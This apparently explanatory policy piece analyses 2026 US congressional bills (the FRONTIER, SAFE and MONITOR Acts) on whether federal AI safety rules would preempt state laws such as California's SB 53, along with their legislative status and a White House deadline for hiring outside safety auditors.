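Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, but its July text barred states only from imposing "new substantive obligations" for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate companies that use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

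Even in this narrower clause, the word "new" is unclear. It could mean only obligations that a state adopts after the federal act, which would leave SB 53 untouched. The sponsors plainly meant the clause to reach further, since the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53 among the bill's targets. A court would have to decide whether that summary justifies reading the clause so broadly.

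The definition of catastrophic risk also limits how much state law the July text would displace. Suppose California wanted developers to publish tests of how well their models calculate drug doses. A fatal dosing error is not a catastrophic risk under the bill, so the ban on state transparency rules would probably not apply. A broader federal definition would cover more dangers but leave states less room to regulate. This limit does not extend to incident reporting, because the bill displaces state rules on "safety or security incidents" even when no catastrophe is involved.

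Supporters of preemption want companies to follow one set of rules. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The groups that wrote to the Senate want a federal minimum that states can exceed, and oppose trading strong state laws for weaker national ones. Their case is strong while no federal law exists, because preemption would replace working rules with regulations that might take years to write. It would weaken if Congress passed something as demanding as the SAFE draft, because requiring state audits as well might add more cost than safety.

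In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argued in June that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan deal. By December, the politics had moved away from preemption. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main bills (SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act) preempts stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy.

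None of them is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends in January. The White House is moving faster, and its AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, though Congress has not yet agreed on what those auditors should check.
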